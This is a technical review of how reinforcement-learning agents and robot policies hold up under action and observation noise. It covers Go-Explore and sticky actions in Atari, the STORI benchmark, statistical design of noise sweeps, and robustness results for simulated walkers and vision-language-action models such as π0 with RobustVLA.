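Researchers at Uber deliberately used determinism, then tried to remove their program's dependence on it. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, was designed for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of precise moves to earn the next reward. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes two phases.

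In the first phase, the program keeps an archive of places it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by loading a saved state of the emulator, and takes random actions from there. It then adds any new places and better routes to the archive. It counts two game states as the same place if their screens match when shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels. Another version uses domain knowledge instead, such as the player's position, room and number of keys. In a deterministic game, the program can also return to a place by replaying the actions that led there, but loading saved states made solving the first level 45 times faster.

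The first phase produces a list of actions that fails if anything in the game changes slightly. In the second phase, a neural network that sees only the screen learns by imitating several of these lists, with noise added to the game.

The original Go-Explore announcement reported scores well above any earlier program's, but the only noise in its tests was up to 30 no-ops. Other researchers objected that sticky actions existed to rule out methods that exploit determinism. They also considered it unfair to compare Go-Explore with programs that had trained without a deterministic simulator. Lehman and colleagues replied that simulators are available for many practical problems and that only the final policy has to cope with randomness. They accepted that some problems require learning in a random world from the start, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem.

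They also tested their existing networks with sticky actions, and then trained new ones with sticky actions in the second phase:

| Game | Trained and tested with no-ops | Same networks, tested with sticky actions | Trained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, with domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, without | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
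| Pitfall, with domain knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

(The announcement's wording swaps the two middle scores for Montezuma's Revenge, which would mean that sticky actions doubled the score of the version without domain knowledge.)

These results provide the comparison that the 2017 experiment lacked. Networks that could handle random starts lost 85%, 45% and about 78% of their scores when sticky actions appeared only in the test. The networks in the last column did much better under the same noise, so at least 209,000, 14,000 and 16,000 points of the first group's losses were avoidable. In the second and third rows, that is nearly all of the drop.

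The claims in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) assume that a test must include randomness but that training may be deterministic. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) adopted sticky actions as the test standard and excluded rival results from easier, mostly deterministic tests. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program under the same standard. The 2021 paper also introduced a version that returns to places by following a learned policy instead of loading a saved state. This version can handle randomness throughout training, which addresses the main objection to the original.

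### STORI's five types of randomness

Sticky actions disturb only the timing of commands. Barsainyan and colleagues built STORI to cover more kinds of uncertainty, which they sort into five types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Action noise | A random action replaces the chosen one 30% of the time |
| Random outside events | In Boxing, the two fighters swap colours about six or seven times per round |
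| Drift | In Breakout, part of the ball's path becomes invisible after 300 steps |
| Indirect observation | The program sees the screen instead of the game's internal state |
| Missing information | In Boxing, the opponent is invisible 70% of the time |

Indirect observation is the normal way to play Atari, so it serves as the baseline for the other four.

Barsainyan and colleagues tested two algorithms, DreamerV3 and STORM, in Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and BankHeist. Both learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, and use its predictions to train the policy. The researchers trained each algorithm three times per setting, for 100,000 steps each time, and tested it in the same setting it was trained in. The table gives average scores, with DreamerV3 first and STORM second.

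| Game | Baseline | Action noise | Outside events | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 61 / 24 | 9 / 9 | 14 / 16 | 15 / 20 |
| Boxing | 84 / 86 | 39 / 29 | 43 / 55 | 42 / 22 |
| Gopher | 3,235 / 3,812 | 1,137 / 1,304 | 11,334 / 951 | 2,191 / 2,315 |
| BankHeist | 562 / 1,016 | 198 / 128 | 664 / 468 | 683 / 268 |

Action noise lowered every score, by 53% to 87%. It is unknown how much of this loss was avoidable, because a random move often can't be undone. In Breakout, one wrong move can make the player miss the ball, while in Boxing the player can retreat and recover. In BankHeist, Barsainyan and colleagues excluded some buttons from the random choice because the noise could otherwise make the robber drop a bomb and die immediately.

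Some scores rose, including DreamerV3's average in Gopher, which more than tripled. The player earns points in Gopher by filling holes, and the outside event sometimes cancels both the filling and the reward. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute the increase to a quirk in how they implemented the cancellation. Scores also varied enormously across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 14,761. In BankHeist with hidden city blocks, DreamerV3 scored 850 and STORM 43. The hidden blocks hardly affected DreamerV3 because it had learned to stay near the city gates and move from city to city, robbing only nearby banks.

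### Do world models learn the randomness?

Barsainyan and colleagues also examined the world models' predictions directly. In BankHeist, they repeated one action for 1,000 steps, first in the baseline game and then in a version where the robber sometimes jumps to another city. The jumps raised the variance of the game's states by about 300, but the models' predicted variance by only about 0.01. The paper's conclusion says the models underestimate variance by a factor of 300, but 300 is the increase in the game's variance, not a ratio.

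The probe is weak evidence in any case. Each step has a 0.1% chance of a jump, so a run of 1,000 steps includes only one on average, and more than a third of such runs include none. A jump also leaves the screen different for some time, which raises the variance over the whole run without making the next frame much harder to predict.

The drift test gave a clearer result. When the game changed, DreamerV3's prediction error became about seven times as large and STORM's about five times as large. In a third test, Barsainyan and colleagues compared predictions that started from a clear screen with those that started from a partly hidden one. They conclude that DreamerV3 depends more on a clear start, but the test had only six cases and DreamerV3's average difference was less than half its standard deviation.

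### From one noise test to another

Barsainyan and colleagues argue that coping with sticky actions doesn't guarantee coping with other kinds of randomness. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because each agent played in the same setting it trained in. Their results also can't be compared directly with DQN's small losses in 2017, since the games, algorithms, amounts of training and type of noise all differ. Sticky actions at 25% usually delay a command by a frame or less, whereas random replacement at 30% makes the player do something else.

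The older experiments are more informative here because some agents trained with one kind of noise and were tested with another. Randomized-NEAT evolved with occasional random actions and then coped well with repeated ("sticky") actions, but not with random starts. Go-Explore's first networks handled random starts but scored much lower with sticky actions. Occasional random actions and sticky actions both push a game slightly off its usual course, so practice with one probably helps with the other. A random start changes the situation once and then leaves the agent in full control, so it gives no practice in correcting errors that keep occurring.

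Tests can also add noise to what an agent sees instead of to its actions. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a test that added increasing noise to the screen images given to trained agents. With some caveats, methods that learn a policy directly held up better than methods that choose actions by their estimated values. That ranking may not hold for action noise.

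Failing a sticky-action test is more informative than passing one. A program that collapses when its commands arrive a few milliseconds late depends on exact timing, which almost any other disturbance would also upset. Passing shows only that a program can tolerate small delays, and the test adds almost no noise if the program rarely changes its action.

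## How should a noise sweep be designed and read?

A test with sticky actions usually measures performance at one noise level. A noise sweep runs the same policy at several levels to produce a curve of performance against noise. Small choices in the setup can change both the curve and the ranking of policies.

### The procedure

This procedure suits simulated robots with continuous actions, where a computer can run thousands of episodes:

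1. Freeze the policy. This means fixing the network's weights, any running averages that rescale its inputs, the control rate, the number of actions it executes before replanning, and whether it samples actions at random.
2. Choose where the noise enters. For action noise, add it to the command just before the machine executes it.
3. Choose the levels. Include zero, the level expected in deployment, and higher levels until the policy does no better than one that never moves. About 20 trial episodes per level are enough to locate the steep part of the curve, where extra levels are most useful.
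4. Prepare a list of random seeds. Each seed fixes a starting state and a sequence of standard normal numbers z. At level σ, the machine executes a + σz, so a seed produces the same pattern of errors at every level, only larger or smaller.
5. Run every seed at every level, and plot average performance against σ with 95% intervals.
6. Do the same with a controller built for each noise level, using the same sensors, motors, control rate and seeds.

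The built controller's score is a lower bound on J*_σ, the best achievable score at noise level σ, so any amount by which it outscores the tested policy is avoidable loss. If there are several such controllers, the best one should be chosen on one set of episodes and scored on another, because otherwise luck inflates its score. For example, if five controllers each succeed 80% of the time and each is tested on 200 separate episodes, the highest of the five scores will be 3.3 percentage points too high on average.

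Gu and colleagues call testing a frozen policy "post-training" evaluation. In their "in-training" evaluation, the noise is also present while the policy learns, so each point on the curve comes from a different policy, as in the 2017 Atari experiment.

### Units and clipping

A value of σ is hard to interpret without the command range and the size of the policy's typical commands. On a command range from −1 to 1, σ = 0.1 is 5% of the range. The standard simulated humanoid in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, accepts commands from −0.4 to 0.4, so the same σ is 12.5% of its range. If the policy's commands are usually around 0.2, noise with σ = 0.1 is half as large as a typical command.

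Simulators usually clip commands that exceed the motors' limits. When a policy commands the maximum, clipping removes noise that would raise the action but keeps noise that lowers it. Zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ therefore lowers the average action by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ per step. Over 100 steps at full throttle, this bias adds up to 40σ, while the random part typically adds up to about 6σ. For a command one σ below the limit, the bias is 0.08σ per step, so clipping mainly affects policies that use extreme commands.

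The test should clip the policy's command to the action limits, add the noise and clip again. The first clip is needed because some networks output values beyond the limits and rely on the simulator to clip them. If a network outputs 1.5 where the limit is 1, noise of σ = 0.1 added before clipping almost never changes the executed action, so the policy appears immune to noise. Without the second clip, noise could produce actions that the machine can't take on command, and the unavoidable loss could then be negative.

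### Time and control rate

Noise that stays fixed for a whole episode acts like the constant disturbances in the earlier table of linear loops. In an integrating system, where every error remains in the state, a fixed error of size σ moves the state by 100σ in 100 steps, while independent errors typically move it by 10σ. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the typical displacement is about 41σ.

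Feedback narrows this gap. In a loop that multiplies the existing deviation by 0.9 at each step, a constant error eventually causes 4.4 times as much deviation as independent noise of the same size. If the factor is 0.4, it causes only 1.5 times as much. Policies that correct slowly therefore look much better under independent noise than under persistent errors.

The axis label may not show whether a sweep varies the mean of the noise or its standard deviation. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) test "noise perturbation" on simulated walkers, but they vary the mean of the Gaussian action noise, not its standard deviation, so their curves measure robustness to a constant bias.

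The effect of a given σ also depends on the control rate. Suppose the command is a speed and σ is 0.1 metres per second. At 10 commands per second, each error lasts a tenth of a second and shifts the robot by about 1 cm, so ten independent errors add up to about 3.2 cm over one second. At 100 commands per second, each error shifts the robot by about 0.1 cm, and a hundred of them add up to about 1 cm. To keep the disturbance per second the same, σ would have to rise to about 0.32 metres per second. If the command is a distance per step, as for the cart, a higher rate increases the disturbance because there are more errors of the same size.

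*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that changing the control rate changes the system under test. The same concern applies to simulators that compute several physics steps per command. If independent noise with standard deviation σ is drawn at each of ten physics steps, the error averaged over one command has a standard deviation of only about 0.32σ.

### How many episodes each level needs

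*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals for success rates from ten trials, using Wilson's formula, which keeps the intervals between 0 and 100%. The interval is 49% to 94% for eight successes and 60% to 98% for nine, so a fall from nine successes to eight is too small to show that noise did harm.

To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, in a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, each level needs about

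[1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent episodes, where p̄ is the average of the two rates.

| Success rates | Episodes per level |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 62 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 |

Detecting a 5-point difference takes more than three times as many episodes as detecting a 10-point difference. Published recommendations are sometimes too low. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences smaller than 10 points. But with 100 episodes at each noise level, a test would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about half the time.

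Experiments on real robots usually have few trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Among the 39 that gave a number of real trials per condition, the most common number was 10. A sweep with seven noise levels and 200 episodes per level would take about 23 hours at one minute per episode, not counting repairs. On a real robot, it may be better to use the available trials on two levels, zero noise and the level expected in deployment.

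Abuelsamen proposes running 40 trials per type of disturbance to rank the types by how much harm they do, and 101 before claiming that a particular type does harm. These numbers come from calculations, and nobody has yet run the full protocol.

### Stopping early

Running episodes in batches and stopping as soon as the difference is significant raises the false-positive rate, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives an overall false-positive rate of about 14%.

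Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, called STEP, for comparing success rates. The user sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and the test can stop earlier. In one experiment, a robot cleaned up a spill with familiar objects 80% of the time and with unfamiliar ones 28% of the time. STEP detected the difference after 8 trials in each condition, out of 50 planned. In another, the same policy succeeded in 59% and 68% of trials in two versions of a kitchen task, and STEP reached no decision after 100 trials of each.

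Early stopping can save more trials when episodes are given graded scores instead of just success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed five simulated comparisons that originally used 2,000 episodes in total. A sequential test on success or failure needed 1,280 episodes, while one that gave partial credit for completed subtasks needed 598. The method requires a bounded score and independent trials.

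A sweep also involves several comparisons. Comparing each of five noise levels with the noise-free condition at the 5% significance level can raise the chance of at least one false positive to 25%. Testing each at the 1% significance level keeps that chance at or below 5%.

### Paired seeds

Using the same seeds at every noise level cancels much of the variation caused by harder starting states and more damaging sequences of errors. Suppose the success rate falls from 90% to 80% between two noise levels, with 12% of seeds succeeding only at the lower level and 2% only at the higher one. About 108 shared seeds are then enough to detect the difference, compared with 199 episodes per level if each level uses different seeds.

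According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), if outcomes in the two conditions have equal variance and correlation ρ, r paired runs are as informative as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so pairing roughly halves the number of episodes needed. Pairing doesn't change the precision of the comparison if ρ is zero, and reduces it if ρ is negative.

Abuelsamen applies the same idea to comparisons between policies. If two policies have different outcomes in 30% of matched trials, 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. With independent trials, detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40% would take 97 trials per policy.

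The correlation may be weak in tasks with many contacts, where a slightly larger error can change which foot lands first and leave the two runs with little in common. Programming mistakes can also destroy the correlation. If the policy and the noise share a random number generator, one extra draw by the policy changes all the later noise, so each source of randomness needs its own generator.

On a real robot, researchers can replay the injected noise exactly but can only approximately repeat everything else. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends using image overlays to match starting positions, and alternating between policies within a session without telling the evaluator which one is running. It describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions, then failed in all 8 trials from the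 same positions after someone reorganised the lab. If the noise-free trials had come before that change and the noisy ones after it, researchers would have attributed the failures to noise. Noise levels should therefore also alternate within a session.

### Training seeds

Testing one frozen policy measures only that policy. A claim about a training method also has to account for differences between training runs. Suppose a method's policies succeed 80% of the time on average under some noise, with a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. If the method's average success rate is estimated from 200 episodes on a single policy, the standard error is 8.5 points, and more episodes can't bring it below 8. Dividing the same 200 episodes among five policies from separate training runs lowers it to 4.5 points.

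Pairing runs by seed helps less here, because two robot-learning methods with different networks may have nothing in common except the seed number. Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 when using the same seeds to train policies with and without an extra policy instrument in an economic simulator. However, both versions used the same algorithm and tended to settle into the same kind of solution when they shared a seed.

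How results are averaged across runs also matters. Wang, Gadot and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. *Physical AI* also recommends it because a few extreme runs can't distort it. But in a robustness test, those runs may be the most important. If one training run in five produces a policy that collapses under noise, the interquartile mean can leave it out, so papers should also report the individual curves.

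### Reducing the curve to one number

Suppose that two policies, A and B, have the following average scores out of 100:

| σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 80 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 54 | 45 | 42 | 39 | 36 |

The curves cross at about σ = 0.31. Suppose also that at σ = 0.2, A scores 100 in four episodes out of five and 0 in the fifth, while B's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 50. Common measures then disagree about which policy is more robust:

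| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at σ = 0.2 | 80 | 45 | A |
| Drop at σ = 0.2 | 20 points | 15 points | B |
| Relative drop at σ = 0.2 | 20% | 25% | A |
| Average score over the sweep (area under the curve divided by its width) | 57.5 | 45.6 | A |
| The same, divided by the noise-free score | 0.58 | 0.76 | B |
| Noise level at half the noise-free score | 0.29 | above 0.5 | B |
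| Noise level at which the score falls to 50 | 0.29 | 0.14 | A |
| Average of the worst tenth of episodes at σ = 0.2 | 0 | 40.5 | B |

Dividing the area under the curve by a policy's own noise-free score favours B because B starts so low. The same thing happened in Rodić's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, which ran a small but complete sweep with noise on the observations instead of the actions. The thesis tested variants of PPO at six noise levels, with five training seeds and 100 episodes per level for each trained policy. On the cart-pole task without noise, a variant with memory scored 229 points less than standard PPO. It scored 132 points more at the highest noise level, but about 99 points less when averaged over the whole sweep. Yet it had the largest area under the curve of all four variants,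 because Rodić divided each area by the variant's own noise-free score.

Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, avoid this problem by dividing every area by that of the same baseline policy. They varied body mass and friction, but the measure works equally well for noise. They prefer the area to the worst score because once the range includes conditions that no policy can handle, the worst score is equally low for every policy, whereas widening the range further leaves the area unchanged.

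The area can still depend on the range if some policies haven't yet failed. Suppose the sweep continues to σ = 0.8, with A scoring 0 from σ = 0.6 onwards and B losing another 3 points per level. B then has the larger area. Weighting each level by its likelihood in deployment is better, if engineers can estimate it. Policy A is the right choice for a robot with noise around 0.1, and policy B for one with noise around 0.4.

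The average score over the worst tenth of episodes, a version of the risk measure called conditional value at risk, reveals failures that the average over all episodes can hide. It needs a graded score, because with pass/fail scoring every policy with a success rate of 90% or less gets zero. It is also less precise than the average over all episodes, since in a run of 200 episodes, for example, only 20 contribute to it.

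None of these measures separates avoidable from unavoidable loss. If a controller built for σ = 0.2 scores 82 at that noise level, then at least 2 points of A's loss and at least 37 of B's were avoidable, even though B's score dropped less.

### What a sweep can miss

By the earlier 3/n rule, a policy that completes 200 episodes without failing could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that repeats a task 1,000 times a day would fail about 15 times a day.

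Higher noise levels make rare failures easier to find. Suppose a robot fails if a single error exceeds 4σ in one direction, where σ is the original standard deviation of the noise. With Gaussian noise, this happens in about 0.16% of 50-step episodes. Doubling the standard deviation raises the rate to 68%, so a short test reveals the weakness. But estimating the failure rate at the original level requires knowing how often the real motor makes large errors.

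Two kinds of noise with the same σ can cause very different failure rates. If a motor is exact 99% of the time and otherwise errs by 10σ in a random direction, its errors have the same standard deviation as the Gaussian noise, but the robot would fail in 22% of episodes. A Gaussian sweep at the correct σ would have missed nearly all of this risk.

Real disturbances can also affect several motors at once. If seven joints each shift the hand by the same small amount, independent errors typically add up to 2.6 times that amount. A voltage drop that weakens all seven motors together shifts the hand by seven times the amount from one joint. A sweep with independent noise on each joint doesn't include shared errors like this at any noise level, but a separate sweep with shared noise could.

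Random noise is even less informative about worst cases. In a robot with 17 motors, most random errors point in directions that have little effect on any one weakness. Over 100 steps of an integrating system, noise with standard deviation σ on each motor typically moves the state by 10σ in a given direction. An adversary that always pushes in that direction, with errors of the same typical overall size, moves it by about 412σ. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues disturbed the observations of a four-legged robot, disturbances chosen by a language model reduced the robot's score more than uniform noise from the same range.

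## How much performance do trained controllers lose in noise tests?

In published tests, simulated walking robots typically lose between a tenth and a third of their score to random action noise. Robot foundation models can lose half or all of their successes to noise that is nominally much weaker. Most of these tests include no controller built for the noise, so they give at most a lower bound on the avoidable loss, as the DREAM-Chunk sweeps do.

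### Walking robots with miscalibrated motors

Ayabe and colleagues tested six algorithms on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Three of the algorithms learn offline, from logged data. BCQ chooses only actions similar to those in the data, TD3+BC adds a penalty for departing from the logged actions, and IQL learns values without evaluating actions that are missing from the data. The other three learn online, by trial and error: PPO, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and SAC, which also rewards varied actions.

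The noise scales each motor's torque by a factor that stays fixed for the whole episode, so it resembles miscalibrated motors more than jittery ones. The random condition raises or lowers each motor's torque by a uniformly random amount of up to 30% (50% for Ant). In the worst-case condition, an evolutionary search looks for the combination of motor strengths that most reduces the policy's score. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes per condition, with the share lost in brackets.

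| Robot | Training | No noise | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 (36%) | 376 (85%) |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 (33%) | 426 (86%) |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 (28%) | 595 (94%) |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 (17%) | 4,180 (42%) |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 (31%) | −1,280 (over 100%) |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 (26%) | 1,427 (75%) |

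The loss depends strongly on the size of the error. When Ayabe and colleagues reduced the error range for Ant from ±50% to ±30%, the offline policies' loss under random scaling fell from 31% to 10%, and their worst-case score rose from −1,280 to 1,689.

Much of the loss is probably avoidable, because a policy with memory could compensate for each motor's strength, except where a weakened motor can't deliver enough torque. In HalfCheetah, PPO scored 5,985 in the worst case found for it. If that is close to its true worst case, PPO should score at least about that much with any motor strengths in the range, including the combination that reduced BCQ from 11,414 to 244. At least 5,700 points of BCQ's loss would then be avoidable.

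### Offline learning or a faster gait?

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline learning makes policies more vulnerable, because the learner can't try actions and see what happens. The Hopper results barely support this, since offline and online policies lost similar shares of their scores. In HalfCheetah, the offline policies lost more but still had the higher average score under random scaling. They had learned from an expert that ran much faster than the online policies, and a faster gait may leave less room for error.

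A second experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Ayabe and colleagues trained the offline algorithms on a log from a less skilled controller, and on a combination of both logs. These are the averages for HalfCheetah:

| Training log | No noise | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Expert and less skilled | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| Less skilled | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |

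When trained on the log of less skilled behavior, the offline policies lost 8% of their performance under random scaling and 41% in the worst case. The online policies lost 17% and 42%, so offline learning alone doesn't make a policy fragile.

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of states and actions in the less skilled log. That can't be the whole explanation, because the combined log contains all of that data and more, yet policies trained on it had lower worst-case scores. Copying a slower, less demanding gait probably helped too. A large gain in robustness doesn't always require a large loss in performance. In Ant, training on the less skilled log reduced the noise-free score only from 4,467 to 3,980 but raised the worst-case score from −1,280 to 1,711.

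### Why altering the logged actions didn't help

Ayabe and colleagues also tried to prepare the offline policies for faulty motors by scaling the actions in the expert log, this time by up to 30% either way for all three robots. They left the recorded rewards and next states unchanged. Random scaling made little difference in Hopper and Ant, but in HalfCheetah it lowered the average score under random noise from 7,756 to 6,260, mostly because IQL did much worse.

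Randomly changing the logged actions makes the log wrong about cause and effect. Suppose the robot applied a torque of 10 and moved forward 5 cm. The altered entry may pair that movement with a torque of 12, which nobody tested. The log also contains no examples of a robot recovering after a faulty motor threw it off balance, so a policy can't learn such corrections from it. If the random changes average out to zero, a policy that learns the average action outputs the original command.

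Adversarial scaling did much more harm, reducing the noise-free average from 10,814 to 857 in HalfCheetah, from 2,533 to 454 in Hopper and from 4,467 to 1,069 in Ant. These scores are close to those of the original policies under attack, which were 595, 376 and 1,689. This would be expected if the policies learned to reproduce the harmful scaling in their own commands and so behaved as if under attack even when the motors worked perfectly.

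### Policies trained to move predictably

Two methods from 2025 try to improve robustness without adding noise to the training, by rewarding regular movement. Both build on SAC. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, replace the reward r with

r + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁).

Here z is a learned summary of the state, and q is a second network's estimate of the probability of the current action, given the previous action and the states before and after the current one. The policy gets more reward when its actions are easy to predict, as in a steady gait. The weight α is at most 0.0001.

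They tested this method, TERL, on six simulated tasks at six levels of additive Gaussian noise, with 20 training runs per task and 30 test episodes per run. The comparison methods were plain SAC, RPC, which limits how much information about the state the policy uses, and LZ-SAC, which rewards actions that are predictable from earlier actions alone. The table shows the percentage of its own noise-free score that each method kept. (The paper labels these numbers "drops".)

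| σ | TERL | RPC | SAC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 94.1 |
| 0.2 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.9 |
| 0.3 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 68.4 |

At σ = 0.3, TERL kept one percentage point more of its noise-free score than SAC did, and RPC kept slightly more than either. The paper's main graph shows a much larger advantage for TERL because it plots scores relative to the best noise-free score in each task. On that scale, TERL starts at 1.00 and SAC at 0.80. Multiplying these by the shares in the table gives about 0.90 and 0.71 at σ = 0.3, so TERL leads by about 0.2 with or without noise. TERL is a better learning algorithm on these tasks, but the sweep provides little evidence that it makes policies more robust to action noise.

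RPC's result is also hard to interpret because its policies scored only 53 on the humanoid walking task, compared with 479 for TERL, so they had little performance to lose. LZ-SAC's larger loss is more informative because it fits the earlier comparison between feedback and open-loop plans. LZ-SAC's bonus ignores the state, so it can discourage the irregular corrections that noise makes necessary.

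You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader measure of regularity. The total correlation of a sequence of states and actions x₁, …, xₙ is

E[log( p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ)) )].

Total correlation measures how much shorter a description of the whole sequence can be than separate descriptions of each part. A repetitive gait has a high total correlation because each stride predicts the next. The exact value is too hard to compute, so the method, MTC, rewards the policy according to how well two networks predict its next state and action from the history.

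MTC had the highest average score at every noise level across eight tasks, but it also started ahead on most of them. According to the paper, this makes robustness hard to compare, so it also looks separately at a task in which a two-legged robot must stand. MTC, RPC and SAC scored almost the same on this task without noise (983, 980 and 985). MTC scored highest under strong action noise, which is better evidence that it is more robust than the average over all tasks is. At least part of SAC's loss on this task was therefore avoidable.

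### How π0 responds to action noise

Guo and colleagues tested several robot foundation models, also called vision-language-action models, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Their 17 kinds of disturbance were the five action faults described earlier, six image faults, three changes to the environment and three to the instruction.

The most robust model was π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. It succeeded in 96.0% of episodes without disturbances, in 52.4% at an action-noise level of 0.05, which the paper describes as 2.5% of the largest allowed value, and in none at 0.1. Plain SAC kept 89% of its score in the walking tasks at three times that level, although that test used Gaussian noise and very different tasks.

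The published noise levels are inconsistent, so it is uncertain how much noise makes π0 fail. In the main comparison, π0 succeeded 63.5% of the time under uniform noise with a half-width of 0.04, which is consistent with the 52.4% success rate at 0.05. But π0 also succeeded 31.4% of the time under Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation the appendix gives as 0.3. Noise that strong can't be less harmful than noise of 0.1 in the same units. If the sweep used uniform noise, a Gaussian standard deviation of about 0.04 would fit the other results.

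A constant offset of 0.03 in every part of the command was especially harmful, reducing π0's success rate to 23.0%, even though uniform noise can produce larger errors at individual steps. A constant offset doesn't partly cancel over time as random errors do, and the demonstrations probably contain few examples of correcting it.

### Training against worst-case actions

Guo and colleagues then developed a training method called RobustVLA. To see how it works, one needs to know how π0 learns. π0 produces a block of actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into actions. During training, the computer mixes a demonstrated block A with random numbers ε:

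Aᵗ = tA + (1 − t)ε, with t between 0 and 1.

A network v receives this mixture and the observation o, and learns to predict the difference between the random numbers and the demonstrated actions. Its loss is

‖v(Aᵗ, o) − (ε − A)‖².

RobustVLA adds a second loss in which the actions A are replaced by A + δ. δ is found by three steps of gradient ascent to maximise this loss, with each component limited to ±0.03. The network is then trained to minimise the sum of the ordinary and worst-case losses. The method also disturbs the images and instructions and trains the model to produce the same actions. It mostly uses the kinds of disturbance that have recently raised the loss most, but also tries those it has used least.

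| Action fault | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 63.5 | 69.8 | 25.4 | 37.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.4 | 36.0 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Constant bias | 23.0 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 24.9 |
| Random jumps to an extreme value | 52.7 | 58.7 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Sudden spikes | 51.7 | 59.7 | 22.2 | 28.8 |
| Average | 44.5 | 53.3 | 17.7 | 25.4 |

The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA is an older model that chooses each part of an action from a list of discrete values. With RobustVLA, π0's success rate without disturbances was 95.5%, almost unchanged. Action faults had lowered the original π0's success rate by an average of 51.5 percentage points. The improvement with RobustVLA shows that at least 8.8 of those points were avoidable, as were at least 19 of the 73 points lost to constant bias.

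Like Ayabe and colleagues' altered logs, this training changes the demonstrated actions without showing the model what they lead to, so it can't teach the model to recover from a disturbed state. Yet the worst-case action loss alone raised π0's average under action faults from 44.5% to 52.8%, while training only on disturbed images and instructions raised it to 48.5%. Training on randomly chosen image and instruction disturbances, without the rest of the method, didn't raise it.

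Guo and colleagues suggest that the action loss prevents the model from copying individual demonstrations too exactly, and that it penalises the examples that the model fits worst. The second explanation is doubtful. If δ hardly changes the network's output, the worst δ adds 0.03 to the size of each component's error m. The squared error then becomes

(|m| + 0.03)² = m² + 0.06|m| + 0.0009.

The extra term grows only in proportion to the error, so it puts more weight on small errors relative to large ones than the ordinary loss does. RobustVLA may help mainly by making the model's own actions more precise, which leaves more room for motor errors. Guo and colleagues found that settings with a lower worst-case loss had higher success rates under action faults (correlation −0.95), but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

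Changing the method's limit from 0.03 to 0.015 or 0.06 made little difference under action faults, with average success rates of 51.8% and 53.2%, though the larger limit lowered the noise-free success rate to 93.9%. In the sweep, RobustVLA's improvement over the original π0 grew from 1.3 percentage points at the lightest noise to 8.7 at the level where the original always failed. The model with RobustVLA still failed more than 90% of the time at that level.

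Guo and colleagues also tested a real arm on four tasks, with ten trials per task for each type of disturbance. To create action faults, they disturbed the motor calibration and interfered with the communication link. Under these faults, π0 sometimes missed or knocked over the bowl it was meant to grasp. On the first task, across all types of disturbance, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time after training on 25 demonstrations and 65.0% after 100. RobustVLA reached 92.5% and 95.0%. These rates include trials with disturbed images and instructions, so they don't show how much RobustVLA helps with action faults alone.

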